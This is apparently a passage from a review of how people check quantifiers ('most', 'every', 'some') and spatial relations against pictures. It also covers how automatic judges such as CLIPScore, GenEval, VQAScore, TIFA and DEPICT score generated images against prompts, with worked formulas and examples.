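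Twelve adults saw yellow and blue dots for 200 milliseconds and judged whether most were yellow. Each adult saw 360 displays, with 5 to 17 dots of each colour. In some displays the dots were scattered at random. In others, each dot of the rarer colour sat beside one of the other colour, or the dots formed two columns with the colours mixed and gaps where a partner was missing. These paired arrangements should have made the task easier if people were pairing dots off. Accuracy hardly differed between the random and paired displays, and in each case it followed the formula with a *w* of 0.30 to 0.33.

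People did much better only when each colour had its own column. They could then answer by finding the longer column, and they were as accurate as people comparing the lengths of two lines.

Pietroski and colleagues tested whether 200 milliseconds was long enough to find the unpaired dots by asking 24 other people to name the colour of the dots without partners. Their *w* was 0.11, far better than that of the people judging "most" in the same kind of display. So people could pair the dots in that time, and pairing was more accurate, but those asked about "most" did not use it.

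#### Subtracting from the total

Estimating the yellow dots gives the number of dots that aren't blue only if all of those dots are yellow. With more colours, a person could estimate each of the other colours and add them up, or estimate all the dots and subtract the blue ones. Earlier work by Halberda and colleagues suggested that adults can estimate about three sets in a single glance (all the dots and two of the colours). Adding should therefore get harder as the number of colours grows, while subtracting always takes two estimates.

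In *Interface Transparency and the Psychosemantics of most*, Lidz, Pietroski and colleagues (2011) showed twelve adults displays with two to five colours for 150 milliseconds. The number of colours did not affect accuracy, and *w* was about 0.3 throughout, even with two colours, when people could have compared blue with yellow directly. When adults judge which of two sets has more, their *w* is usually about 0.11 to 0.14.

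Subtraction could produce a gap of this size. For example, if 16 of 28 dots are blue, a person whose *w* is 0.15 would make errors about 9% of the time when comparing the 16 directly with the other 12. If the person instead subtracts the estimated number of blue dots from the estimated total, the estimate of the total has a standard deviation of 4.2, and any error in the blue estimate counts twice, once in the subtraction and once in the comparison. The error rate then rises to about 27%, assuming the two estimates err independently, which is the same as for a direct comparison with a *w* of 0.32. Lidz and colleagues also allowed for the noise that would arise if people convert their estimates to whole numbers before comparing them, as they may do.

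*Uniformity of verification strategies within and across individuals* (Shah, Knowlton and colleagues, 2025) tested the subtraction account on individuals. Thirty people judged "most of the dots are blue" on one day and "more of the dots are blue" on another. For every person, a model that used subtraction for "most", direct comparison for "more" and the same *w* on both days did better than a model that used direct comparison for both words and a separate *w* for each day. However, the "most" displays had several colours and the "more" displays had only two, so the displays could also have contributed to the difference between the two tasks.

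### Does the meaning fix the procedure?

In their Interface Transparency Thesis, Lidz and colleagues argue that people tend to check a sentence using the procedure that most directly mirrors how they represent its meaning. They accept that people can use other methods, such as counting or asking a friend, but predict that people will sometimes pass over a more accurate method because it doesn't mirror that representation.

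One objection is that showing people hundreds of brief displays would push anyone towards quick estimates. In *Semantic verification is flexible and sensitive to context*, Register, Mollica and Piantadosi gave each of about 300 people a single display with no time limit, then asked how they had decided. When 19 dots were scattered at random, nearly half said they had counted. People estimated more often with 39 dots, and when those dots came in pairs, about a fifth said they had used the pairs. In a second experiment, fewer people counted when they had 20 displays to judge instead of one or four. These results depend on what people said they did, but those who said they counted were slower and more accurate than those who said they estimated.

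Even here, most people preferred comparing numbers to pairing dots, as Pietroski and colleagues had found. But when the colour with fewer dots covered more area, and the question was simply "Which has most?", about a quarter of people chose by area.

Kotek, Sudo and Hackl (2015), in *Experimental investigations of ambiguity*, questioned whether "most" has only one meaning. A survey report that reads "Most respondents (34%) live in the South" uses "most" for the largest group, even though that group is less than half of the total. Blue is also the largest group, but less than half, in a display of seven blue, four red and four yellow dots. Kotek and colleagues let 251 people look at such pictures for as long as they liked. People usually rejected "most of the dots are blue", but they accepted it more often than "more than half of the dots are blue". Hunter, Lidz and colleagues, in *On how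 verification tasks are related to verification procedures*, replied that the conditions that make a sentence true are a separate matter from how people check it, so a second meaning for "most" would not show how people check the first.

The thesis is only that people have a bias, so it is compatible with people counting when they have time. The results from brief displays are good evidence that people can ignore an easier or more accurate method, but weaker evidence that they do so because of the word's meaning. Hunter and Wellwood (2023) take a middle position, in which "most" has a single meaning that permits both counting and estimating but still limits the choice of method. People who label images without a time limit probably behave more like Register and colleagues' participants, who counted small groups and estimated large ones.

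### "Each", "every" and "all"

The sentences "Each big dot is blue", "every big dot is blue" and "all the big dots are blue" are true of the same pictures. In *The mental representation of universal quantifiers*, Knowlton and colleagues (2022) had people judge such sentences and then estimate how many big dots there had been. People estimated better after "every" or "all" than after "each". The researchers concluded that people attend to the dots one at a time when they read "each", but treat them as a group and remember its size when they read "every" or "all". The choice of word can therefore affect what people notice even when it doesn't change the correct answer.

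Some mistakes with quantifiers change the answer. When shown three boys on horses and a fourth horse with no rider, many young children say that "every boy is riding a horse" is false, and point to the spare horse. They behave as if the sentence also required every horse to have a rider. Philip (1995) explained this as a difference in grammar, in which children apply "every" to whole events of riding instead of to boys alone.

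Crain and colleagues (1996) attributed children's errors to the task. When every boy in a picture already has a horse, the picture gives no reason to ask whether a boy might be without one, so the child looks for some other point to the question. Children did much better after stories in which a character had considered doing something else. Similarly, a negative sentence is easier to check when the context gives a reason for it.

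Adults make the mistake too, which is hard to explain by an immature grammar. In *Shortcuts to Quantifier Interpretation in Children and Adults* (2006), Brooks and Sekerina asked people to choose the picture that matched a sentence such as "Every alligator is in a bathtub". Each picture had either alligators or bathtubs left over, so people had to work out which leftovers mattered. Children under nine made many errors, and so did some of the 21 adults. Brooks and Sekerina suggested that both groups take a shortcut: they look for a one-to-one match without working out which noun "every" applies to. A person labelling generated images could make the same mistake and reject an accurate image because it contains an extra horse.

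### "Some" and "not all"

If all the cups in a picture are red, "some of the cups are red" is logically true, because "some" requires only one example. In conversation, though, "some" often suggests "not all", since a speaker who knew that all the cups were red would normally say so.

In *Some utterances are underinformative*, Bott and Noveck (2004) studied how adding "not all" to the meaning of "some" affects speed and accuracy. People used general knowledge instead of pictures to judge sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals", which is true if "some" allows "all" and false if "some" rules out "all". People told to read "some" as "some but not all" were slower and less accurate than those told to read it as "some and possibly all", even when both readings led to the same response. Without instructions, people split between the two readings, and those who answered "false" took longer.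 When people had to respond within 900 milliseconds, 72% answered "true", compared with 56% when they had three seconds.

These results suggest that inferring "not all" is an extra step that people can skip under time pressure. Part of the delay may come from checking, though, because "some but not all" requires finding both an example and an exception. Later eye-movement studies gave mixed results on how general the delay is. Huang and Snedeker (2009) found that listeners were slow to use "not all" to work out which picture a speaker meant, while Grodner and colleagues (2010) found no such delay with different materials.

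Two careful people can therefore disagree about whether an image in which every cup is red matches a request for "some red cups", even if neither has misread the image.

### How stable are one person's meanings?

People also differ in how large a share they require for words like "most" and "many". Sarafoglou, Giacobello and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Representations Stable?*, asked whether each person's standards stay the same over time. They reanalysed an experiment in which 63 people read sentences with invented words, such as "Most of the gleerbs are fizzda", then a statement giving a percentage, such as "20% of the gleerbs are fizzda". Participants judged whether the first sentence was true, and repeated the task about two weeks later.

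For each person and word, Sarafoglou and colleagues estimated a threshold (the percentage at which the person starts to accept the word), how gradually acceptance increases above that threshold, and how often the person answers by mistake. A model that let these values change between sessions fit the answers far better than one that kept them exactly the same. The original researchers had concluded that thresholds were stable. The two conclusions are closer than they seem, because average thresholds changed by at most about one percentage point, and people with a high threshold for "most" in one session generally had a high one in the other.

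Each person's thresholds also kept the same order across sessions, so someone who accepted "many" at a lower percentage than "most" did so both times. This result is less certain, because it reversed when Sarafoglou and colleagues used narrower assumptions about the likely values.

Switching from percentages to pictures made a much larger difference. In a new experiment, 178 people judged the words against written percentages in one session and against displays of 432 coloured dots in another.

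| Quantifier | Average threshold with written percentages | Average threshold with dots |
|---|---|---|
| more than half | 50% | 39% |
| most | 51% | 42% |
| many | 40% | 26% |

People probably don't think 40% is more than half. Sarafoglou and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of estimating so many dots shifted the thresholds, and they found that answers to the dot displays were less consistent overall. In both versions, people made more errors with "few" and "fewer than half" than with "many", "most" and "more than half", much as they make more errors with negative sentences than with affirmative ones.

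### What a check of each quantifier requires

How much of a picture a person must see before answering depends on the quantifier and often on whether the answer is "true" or "false".

| Sentence | To show it is true | To show it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Some cups are red | One red cup | Every cup |
| All the cups are red | Every cup | One cup of another colour |
| No cups are red | Every cup | One red cup |
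| Some but not all cups are red | One red cup and one of another colour | Every cup |
| There are exactly five cups | The whole scene | A sixth cup, or the whole scene if there are fewer than five |
| Most of the cups are red | Enough red cups to exceed half the total | Enough other cups to reach half the total |

A single counterexample refutes "all the cups are red", so a person can stop at the first blue cup. To confirm "exactly five", someone must search the whole scene for a sixth cup, and most people can't recognise five items at a glance. Confirming or refuting "most" also depends on the whole scene. A person who knows that there are 28 cups can stop at the fifteenth red one, but must first find out that there are 28.

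Quantifiers also differ in how much memory is needed to check them. One mathematical approach, described in *Encoding and Verification Effects of Generalized Quantifiers*, treats each quantifier as a simple machine that inspects objects one at a time. The machine for "all" has to store only whether it has found an exception, the machine for "at least five" has to count to five, and the machine for "most" has to keep a running comparison that can grow without limit. The approach predicts that people will be fastest with "all", "some" and "no", slower with numbers and slowest with "most", at least when they inspect the objects one by one.

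## Experiments on spatial relations

To check "the cup is left of the plate", a person has to find both objects and then compare their positions. Franconeri, Scimeca and colleagues (2012), in *Flexible visual processing of spatial relationships*, use an example to explain why the comparison is an extra step. If a keyboard is at horizontal position 4 and a mouse is at position 6, a person still has to subtract one number from the other to work out that the mouse is to the right.

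A scene contains many more relations than objects. A row of *n* objects has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 left-right pairs, so four objects have six relations and ten have 45. People feel as though they see all these relations at once, but Franconeri and colleagues think this is an illusion.

### Searching for a relation

In *Spatial attention and the apprehension of spatial relations*, Logan (1994) used a search task to measure how hard the comparison is. Each item on the screen was a dash paired with a plus. In one experiment, people looked for a pair with the dash on the left among pairs with the plus on the left. In another, they looked for a dash above a plus among pluses above dashes. Only the arrangement of the two symbols distinguished the target from the other pairs.

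In such experiments, researchers vary the number of items and calculate how much time each extra one adds. If people can take in the whole display at once, as when they look for a red bar among green ones, extra items add almost no time. In Logan's experiments, each extra pair often added more than 30 milliseconds when the target was present and more than 60 when it was absent. One would expect this two-to-one ratio if people examined the pairs one by one, because on average they would find a target after examining about half the pairs but would have to examine all of them to conclude that it was absent.

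Neither practice nor seeing a picture of the target instead of a description removed the difficulty. The search became very easy when the target pair contained different symbols from the others, so people had no trouble recognising the symbols. A strict one-by-one search may still be too simple an explanation. Heaton and Hummel (2024), in *Modeling negatively accelerating search slopes in a relational search task*, describe seven similar experiments with coloured Xs and Os and larger displays, in which each further pair added less time than the one before.

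### Moving attention from one object to the other

Franconeri and colleagues propose that people work out a spatial relation by shifting their attention from one object to the other and registering the direction of the shift. If attention moves left and lands on the cup, the cup is on the left. *Asymmetric Coding of Categorical Spatial Relations in Both Language and Vision* (Roth and Franconeri, 2012) describes a second version, in which people first attend to both objects as a group and then narrow their attention to one side. The main alternative is that people attend to both objects throughout the comparison.

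Franconeri and colleagues showed students two coloured circles and two coloured diamonds for 120 milliseconds. The students had to say how the colours of one kind of shape were arranged, for example whether the cyan circle was left or right of the orange one. They kept their eyes on the centre of the screen, and the researchers repeatedly told them to attend to both objects at once. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a signal that becomes stronger on the side of the head opposite to where a person is attending.

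Attention moved despite the instructions. Between 200 and 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the signal shifted towards the relevant object closer to the centre. When the students also had to identify a blurred letter, the shift came later and went to the farther object. They judged the relation correctly on 97% of trials without the letter and 93% with it. The analysis included only ten people, and although the recordings show that attention shifts during these judgments, they don't show that people would fail without the shift.

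It is less clear which object people attend to first. Logan and Sadler (1996), in *A computational analysis of the apprehension of spatial relations*, assumed that attention goes from the reference object (the plate, in "the cup is left of the plate") to the object being located (the cup). Roth and Franconeri asked questions such as "Is red left of green?" and made one object appear slightly before the other. People answered faster when the objects appeared in the order the question mentioned them, which suggests that attention goes from the located object to the reference object. Kluth, Burigo and Knoeferle (2016), in *Shifts of Attention During Spatial Language Comprehension*, also cite an eye-tracking study in which people listening to German sentences often looked from the located object to the reference object. They frequently looked from the reference object to the located object only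 when they had to wait for the end of the sentence before answering, and they were equally accurate whether or not they looked in that direction. The order therefore seems to depend on the wording and the task.

### Containment and support

Other relations seem to take much less effort. *The Perception of Relations* (Hafri and Firestone, 2021) reviews evidence that people see containment (an apple in a bowl) and support (a book on a table) in much the same way as they see colour or shape. People can tell inside from outside when a picture appears for less than 50 milliseconds, and can tell whether an object is stable on its support after 50 to 100 milliseconds. They also notice a small change in the position of two circles more easily when it changes the relation between them, for example from containment to overlap.

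People notice these relations even when they are looking for something more specific. In *A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup*, Hafri, Bonner and colleagues (2024) asked people to pick out a target image, such as a phone in a basket, from a rapid series. People wrongly picked images with the same relation, such as a knife in a cup, more often than images with a different one, such as a marker resting on a bin. The knife and the cup look nothing like the phone and the basket, so the shared relation must have caused the confusion.

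These findings do not directly contradict Logan's. Hafri and Firestone distinguish relations in which objects physically affect each other from those that only compare positions, and note that relations without contact often take more effort. Franconeri and colleagues accept that people may recognise some familiar arrangements as wholes. The tasks also differed, since recognising the relation in one brief picture is easier than finding one pair among eight. Still, the contrast suggests that someone checking a generated image will more readily notice a cup floating above the plate it should rest on than a cup on the wrong side of the plate.

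### Good, acceptable and bad positions

"Above" can fit a scene better or worse, while "inside" is nearly all or nothing. Logan and Sadler proposed that people judge spatial words like these with a spatial template, a mental map of how well the word fits each position around the reference object. The template has good, acceptable and bad regions. For "above", positions directly over the object are good, those up and to one side are acceptable, and those level with it or lower are bad. To use the template, a person identifies the two objects, decides which direction counts as up, places the template on the reference object and checks which region the other object is in.

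The regions describe people's ratings but do not explain how people arrive at them. Regier and Carlson (2001), in *Grounding spatial language in perception*, offered a calculation called the attentional vector-sum model. Kluth and colleagues set out its steps, which for a ball and a table are as follows:

1. Find the focus of attention, which is the point on the tabletop directly below the ball, or the closest point to that if the ball is off to one side.
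2. Give every point of the table a weight, *a* = exp(−*d* / (*λσ*)). Here *d* is the point's distance from the focus, *σ* is the ball's distance from the focus, and *λ* controls how widely attention spreads.
3. Draw an arrow from each point to the ball, multiply it by the point's weight and add up all the arrows.
4. Measure the angle *δ* between the combined arrow and straight up, and convert it to a score, *g* = slope × *δ* + intercept. The slope is negative, so larger angles score lower.
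5. Multiply *g* by a height factor, which is close to 1 when the ball is well above the tabletop and close to 0 when it is well below.

Suppose the tabletop is four units wide, and five points at positions 0 to 4 stand for the whole table. The ball is at position 5, one unit beyond the right-hand edge, and two units up. The focus is then the right-hand edge, and the ball is √5, or about 2.24 units, from it. With *λ* set to 1, the weights and arrows are:

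| Point on the tabletop | Distance from focus | Weight | Arrow to the ball (right, up) | Weighted arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 1, 2 | 1.00, 2.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.64 | 2, 2 | 1.28, 1.28 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.41 | 3, 2 | 1.23, 0.82 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.26 | 4, 2 | 1.05, 0.52 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.17 | 5, 2 | 0.84, 0.33 |

The weighted arrows add up to about 5.4 units right and 4.95 up, which is 47 degrees from vertical. With a slope of −1/90 per degree and an intercept of 1, the score *g* is 0.47. One simple height factor for a flat tabletop is 1 / (1 + e^(−*h*)), where *h* is the ball's height above it. When the ball is two units up, this factor is 0.88, so the final rating is 0.47 × 0.88, or about 0.42. The same ball over the middle of the table has an angle of zero and a rating of 0.88.

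These settings are only for illustration. In practice, researchers choose the values that best fit people's ratings.

The weights matter because the angle to the ball depends on where on the table the line starts. A line from the nearest edge is 27 degrees from vertical and a line from the centre is 56, and the model's 47 falls between them. The nearest edge counts most when the ball is close, but when the ball is far away, *σ* is large, so attention spreads over the whole table and the centre counts for more. Regier and Carlson found the same pattern in people's ratings.

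The model accounted for the results of all seven of their rating experiments. Kluth and colleagues then built a version in which attention moves from the ball to the table, and it accounted for the same data, covering 337 positions above ten shapes. So the ratings support the geometry but can't show which way attention moves.

#### Ratings and truth

A middling rating could mean that the sentence is only partly true, or that it is true but a speaker would normally put it another way. Vanooteghem and Schaeken (2025), in *A Pragmatic Model of Spatial Language*, favour a version of the second explanation. In their model, "above" fits less well as the angle grows, but people rate a description by how likely they would be to say it rather than reporting the fit directly. For a ball straight over the table, no other description is better than "above", but for a ball off to one side, "above and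 to the right" often is. This would explain why people rate perfectly aligned positions even higher than the angle alone predicts.

The model also predicts a lower rating for "above the table" when a lamp stands between the ball and the table, because a speaker might say "above the lamp" instead. The rating should drop more when the ball is far from the table. In an experiment with 20 people, an extra object did lower the ratings. Distance affected ratings for words such as "above" and "left" only when the extra object was there, and the bonus for perfect alignment appeared only when it was not. The evidence for these last two effects was moderate, and some people's ratings showed no effect of angle.

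The same people also judged whether the descriptions were true or false, and nearly all of them answered "true" almost every time. Vanooteghem and Schaeken could not analyse these answers. They tested each simple direction on 21 squares of a seven-by-seven grid, which is the number of squares on the named side of the central object. People apparently accepted "left" as true of almost anything on the left, even where they gave it a low rating. The procedure may have exaggerated this, since people who kept giving the same answer could choose to skip similar trials. In earlier experiments, people answered "true" more often and faster when the angle was small.

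### Whose left?

To measure an angle from "left" or "up", people first have to decide which direction that is. Psychologists call the set of directions a person uses a reference frame. If a photograph shows a car facing the camera and a dog on the left side of the picture, the dog is to the viewer's left but to the right of someone sitting in the car. In ordinary use, "left of the car" can mean either the viewer's left or the car's own left. The two frames agree if the car faces away from the camera. A plate has no front, so "left of a plate" normally means the viewer's left.

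"Above" can be ambiguous too, because "up" can be defined by gravity, the object's top or the viewer's head. People seldom notice because these directions usually match. Carlson-Radvansky and Irwin (1993), in *Frames of reference in vision and language*, separated them by showing objects turned on their sides and having some people lie down to look at the pictures. When the directions differed, people mostly used "above" according to gravity. They sometimes went by the object's top instead, for example saying that a fly is above a fallen bottle when it hovers beyond the cap. The orientation of their heads had little influence.

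These results give a reasonable default for "above", though people don't always follow it. They help less with "left", because gravity doesn't distinguish left from right and the choice is between the viewer's left and the object's. Vatsa and colleagues' default of the viewer's left makes scoring consistent, but it can still lead to an image being marked wrong when the person who wrote the prompt meant the car's left.

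### Why "above" is faster than "below"

In the star-and-plus task, people check sentences with "above" faster than sentences with "below", even though "the star is above the plus" and "the plus is below the star" are true of the same pictures. Part of the reason could be that "below" takes longer to understand, but the difference also depends on where people look. Yuan, Uttal and Franconeri (2016) report in *Are Categorical Spatial Relations Encoded by Shifting Visual Attention between Objects?* that earlier researchers found "above" kept its advantage when people were told to attend to the top object, which they tend to do anyway. "Below" became faster when people attended to the bottom object or when that object stood out more.

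The attention account can explain both results. A person who shifts attention upwards to the star learns that the star is on top. To learn that the plus is at the bottom, they have to shift back down or work it out. Someone who has registered "star above plus" can check a sentence in that form at once, but has to convert a sentence like "plus below star" first.

Yuan and colleagues tested this without using the words. People saw two coloured circles, one above the other, for a quarter of a second, while remembering four consonants to make it hard to describe the circles to themselves. They then said either where one of the circles had been or which of two colours they had seen. When the circles appeared above and below the point where people were looking, 85% of first eye movements went up. People then recalled the position of the top circle in 827 milliseconds and the bottom one in 913.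 There was no reliable difference for colours, so the top circle was not simply easier to remember.

The evidence was weaker when people's eyes started on one of the circles. They recalled that circle's colour much faster than the other's, but recalled the two positions about equally fast. Yuan and colleagues argue that shifting attention to the other circle had offset the first circle's head start. This is plausible, but it is less direct evidence than a clear advantage for the other circle would have been. The difference between "above" and "below" is one of speed, so a judge has no reason to score the two sentences differently.

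### Descriptions without a single correct answer

Two careful people can disagree about "the dog is left of the car" because they use different frames of reference, and both may be applying their frame correctly. Collecting more votes would show which frame is more popular, but specifying "on the left side of the picture" in the question would remove the disagreement.

People may agree on the frame of reference and the ball's position but still disagree about whether a ball beyond the table's edge is above the table, because "above" has no exact boundary. Measuring the angle more precisely wouldn't settle the disagreement. For such images, the share of people who answer "yes" is more informative than the majority's answer, and a judge that disagrees with the majority isn't necessarily wrong. Some automatic judges that compare the positions of detected objects therefore leave an undecided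 zone between a clear "yes" and a clear "no".

Wang and Hafri (2026), in *When “in” overrides “near”*, report that seeing containment interferes with judgments of proximity. A ball in a box is very close to the box, but most people's intuition is that it isn't "near" the box. An image of a ball inside a box could therefore pass a distance test for "a ball near a box" and still look wrong to the person who asked for it.

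Adding "not" doesn't make any of these boundaries sharper. "The ball is not above the table" is clearly false when the ball is over the middle and clearly true when it is on the floor. In between, it is as doubtful as "above", and people who draw the line in different places will disagree about both sentences. A judge might score "not above" by subtracting the score for "above" from 1, which would give the ball beyond the edge 0.58. But if its 0.42 for "above" partly reflects a preference for saying "above and to the right", then 0.58 is too high, because an unusual description can still be true.

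## How automatic judges turn a prompt and an image into a score

An automatic judge, like a person checking a sentence about a star and a plus, has to put the words and the picture into a common format to compare them. That format determines which mistakes can affect the score.

### Similarity between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image or a text. The model CLIP learned to give matching images and texts similar embeddings by training on 400 million images and their captions from the web. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) used this similarity to score captions without comparing them to human-written ones. Developers of image generators then adopted the score to check images against prompts.

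CLIPScore is based on cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two embeddings. If **v** is the image's embedding and **t** is the text's, then:

similarity = (**v** · **t**) / (|**v**| |**t**|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two lists and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows that the lists represent, so that only the arrows' directions affect the result. For the short embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. It would be 1 if the arrows pointed the same way and 0 if they were at right angles.

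CLIP represents the whole prompt as a single list of numbers, which it computes without using the image. Lin, Pathak and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* that CLIP often treats a text as a "bag of words", confusing "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". It could similarly confuse a red cup beside a white plate with a white cup beside a red plate. The scale is also hard to interpret. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) note in *Davidsonian Scene Graph* that a CLIPScore of 0.3 is rather low for a realistic image but high for pixel art. A low score doesn't show which part of the prompt the image got wrong.

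### Object detectors and geometric rules

*GenEval* (2023) uses a separate test for each kind of requirement. Its 553 prompts follow fixed patterns, so the program has a list of the objects, numbers, colours or positions to look for. Kamath and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. An object detector finds the objects in the image, draws a box around each one and traces its outline.
2. The program uses the labelled boxes to check which objects are present and how many there are.
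3. For colour, it blanks out the background inside the box and uses CLIP to choose among ten colour names.
4. For position, it compares the coordinates of the two boxes, with a minimum gap and a limit on how much they may overlap.

In simplified form, the rule for "a cup left of a plate" is:

x(cup) < x(plate) − *b*, and overlap ≤ *m*

Here *x* is the horizontal centre of a box, *b* is the minimum gap and *m* is the largest permitted overlap. The rule has a sharp cutoff, whereas people's ratings of "left" or "above" change gradually, but anyone can inspect the rule and see why an image failed.

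Some correct images fail because the geometric test is too simple. A suitcase under a table lies largely inside the table's box, so the limit on overlap can rule it out. Others fail because of the detector, which was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Kamath and colleagues show a correctly placed toothbrush that the detector labelled as a bird. They suggest this happened because toothbrushes in COCO tend to be in bathrooms or people's hands, while birds tend to be in the sky. The colour test has trouble with objects with holes, because some of the background remains visible.

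Detectors also can't check many things people ask for, such as a style, an activity or the weather. Researchers still use GenEval, though usually with other judges. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a study of generator training, reports results from GenEval's original detector alongside scores from vision-language models.

### One question about the whole prompt

A vision-language model can check any requirement that someone can put into a question. The simplest way to use one is to ask about the entire prompt. Lin and colleagues call the resulting whole-prompt score VQAScore, after "visual question answering":

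VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{prompt}'? Please answer yes or no.")

The vertical bar means "given". A vision-language model produces its answer piece by piece, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. VQAScore is the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the answer. If that probability is 0.95 for one image and 0.60 for another, the model would answer "Yes" to both, but the first image gets a higher score.

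Unlike CLIP, the model processes the question and the image together. In many vision-language models, though, the image comes first and each part of the input can affect only the parts after it, so the question can't change how the model represents the image. Lin and colleagues trained their own model, CLIP-FlanT5, so that the question and the image can each affect how the other is represented. They compare this to the way people look at a picture differently depending on their task.

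They also argue that splitting a prompt into small questions can destroy its meaning. The Davidsonian Scene Graph method split "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily" into questions such as "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?". An image in which the person on the phone is angry and the seated person is happy could pass both.

A whole-prompt score needs no special treatment for "a street with no cars", because the question includes the word "no", but the result depends on how well the model handles negation. However, an image that gets a small detail of a long prompt wrong may still get a high score, and a low score doesn't show what is wrong.

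### Checklists

#### Writing the questions

Hu and colleagues designed TIFA to show which requirements an image meets. The language model GPT-3 picks out the elements of the prompt, then writes two questions about each. For "three" in "a photo of three dogs", one question is "Are there three dogs?", with the expected answer "yes". The other is "How many dogs are there?", with the choices 1, 2, 3 and 4.

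Some of these questions are poor. For a prompt about a wet dog on a beach next to the ocean, GPT-3 wrote "What type of place is this?" twice, once with the answer "beach" and once with "ocean". To filter out such questions, TIFA has a second language model answer each one from the prompt alone, and discards any question where its answer differs from GPT-3's. Hu and colleagues examined 1,000 of the remaining questions and answers and found only seven unreasonable.

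A vision-language model then answers the questions from the image. The checklist score is the share of answers that match:

TIFA = (1/*N*) Σ 1[answer from image = expected answer]

*N* is the number of questions, and the expression 1[...] equals 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't.

When two questions cover the same detail, that detail counts twice in the score. Cho and colleagues' Davidsonian Scene Graph is meant to produce exactly one question for each detail in the prompt and no others. A language model first breaks the prompt into short entries, such as (cup), (cup, red) and (left of, cup, plate). It then turns each entry into a yes/no question and lists which questions depend on others. Experts checked the questions for 30 prompts and judged 97.5% of the questions unique, compared with 65.4% for TIFA.

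Checklist scores depend on who or what writes the questions. When Ban and colleagues had a second language model rewrite the checklists for *Arena-T2I Hard*, the scores of all 11 generators fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but no generator moved more than one place in the ranking. Scores from different checklists are therefore not directly comparable, even when the checklists rank the generators similarly.

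#### Questions that depend on other questions

Vision-language models sometimes contradict themselves. In one of Cho and colleagues' examples, a model answered "no" to "Is there a car?" and "yes" to "Is the car playing soccer?". A dependency graph prevents the second answer from earning credit by linking each question to the questions it presupposes, called its parents. If the answer to a parent is "no", the questions that depend on it count as "no" too.

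Suppose the prompt is "two red cups left of a plate" and the image shows only a plate. The model might answer as follows:

| Question | Parents | Model's answer | Answer after applying dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there cups? | none | no | no |
| Is there a plate? | none | yes | yes |
| Are there two cups? | cups | no | no |
| Are the cups red? | cups | yes | no |
| Are the cups left of the plate? | cups, plate | yes | no |

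The image scores 3 out of 5 without the dependencies and 1 out of 5 with them. A judge could also leave out the questions about the missing cups, which would make the score 1 out of 2.

Cho and colleagues compared all three methods with people's answers. The vision-language model PaLI's answers to individual questions matched people's 65.2% of the time when dependencies were ignored, 71.4% when the dependent questions were left out, and 73.8% when those questions were counted as "no". The correlation with people's overall ratings of the images hardly changed. The dependency rule therefore seems to help mainly with finding which requirements an image fails, and less with ranking images.

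A missing object can affect a large part of a long checklist. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, questions depend on one another in chains up to five levels deep, so if the model fails to detect a small cup, every question about that cup also fails.

#### Averages that hide a failure

TIFA gives full credit for a correct answer even if the model was barely more confident in it than in the alternative. Soft-TIFA, which Kamath and colleagues introduced with GenEval 2, uses the probability of the expected answer instead. It has one question for each atom of the prompt and combines the probabilities with one of two averages:

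arithmetic mean = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

geometric mean = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The arithmetic mean estimates the share of atoms that are correct. The geometric mean falls further when one probability is low, so Kamath and colleagues use it to estimate whether the whole prompt is correct.

Both averages dilute a single failure when there are many questions. Suppose the failed requirement has a probability of 0.05 and each of the others has 0.98:

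| Checklist | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 questions, one failed | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| 30 questions, one failed | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 30 questions, none failed | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Someone who asked for 30 things would probably notice if the image lacked the main one, but the arithmetic mean drops by only 0.03. The geometric mean drops by 0.09, which is still small for an image that fails the prompt under a strict standard. The geometric mean is also sensitive to how confident the model is. If the model gave the failed requirement a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.05, the geometric mean would fall from 0.89 to 0.78, even though the image would be just as faithful.

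### When the faithful answer is "no"

For the prompt "a street with no cars", a natural checklist question is "Is there a car?", and the answer should be "no" if the image matches the prompt. A judge that uses the fixed-yes rule still takes the probability of "yes" as the score. If the vision-language model correctly gives "yes" a probability of 0.05 for an empty street and 0.95 for a street with a car, the rule turns those correct answers into the wrong ranking, with the street with a car first.

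A checklist can avoid this fault. TIFA's formula compares the answer with an expected one, which could be "no", and Soft-TIFA's also allows any expected answer. But *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that later checklist judges simplified the comparison by expecting "yes" every time.

Rewording the question as "Is the street free of cars?" would make "yes" the right answer, but the model would have to interpret the negation while looking at the image. Elfatairy and colleagues instead counted "no" as a match, which requires someone to decide beforehand which answer to expect.

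#### The agreement rule

DEPICT gets the expected answer from the prompt automatically. The same vision-language model answers each question twice, once from the image and once from the prompt alone. For the second answer, the instructions tell it to say what a faithful image should show. Let *v* be the probability of "yes" from the image and *t* the probability of "yes" from the text. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the agreement score is:

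*a* = *v* × *t* + (1 − *v*) × (1 − *t*)

If the two answers are independent, the first part is the probability that both are "yes", and the second is the probability that both are "no". DEPICT uses the model's probability of "no" in place of 1 − *v* and 1 − *t*. The model may give some probability to words other than "yes" and "no", which lowers the score.

For "a street with no cars", suppose that the text gives "yes" a probability of 0.05. The table also includes an intermediate rule that Ramos and colleagues tested, which keeps only the first part of the formula:

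| Image | "Yes" from the image | Fixed-yes rule | Both "yes" only | Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty street | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.905 |
| Street with a car | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.095 |

Only the agreement rule ranks the empty street first. Multiplying by the answer from the text lowers both scores, but without the second part of the formula, a "no" from both the text and the image adds nothing to the score.

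#### Weighting and merging

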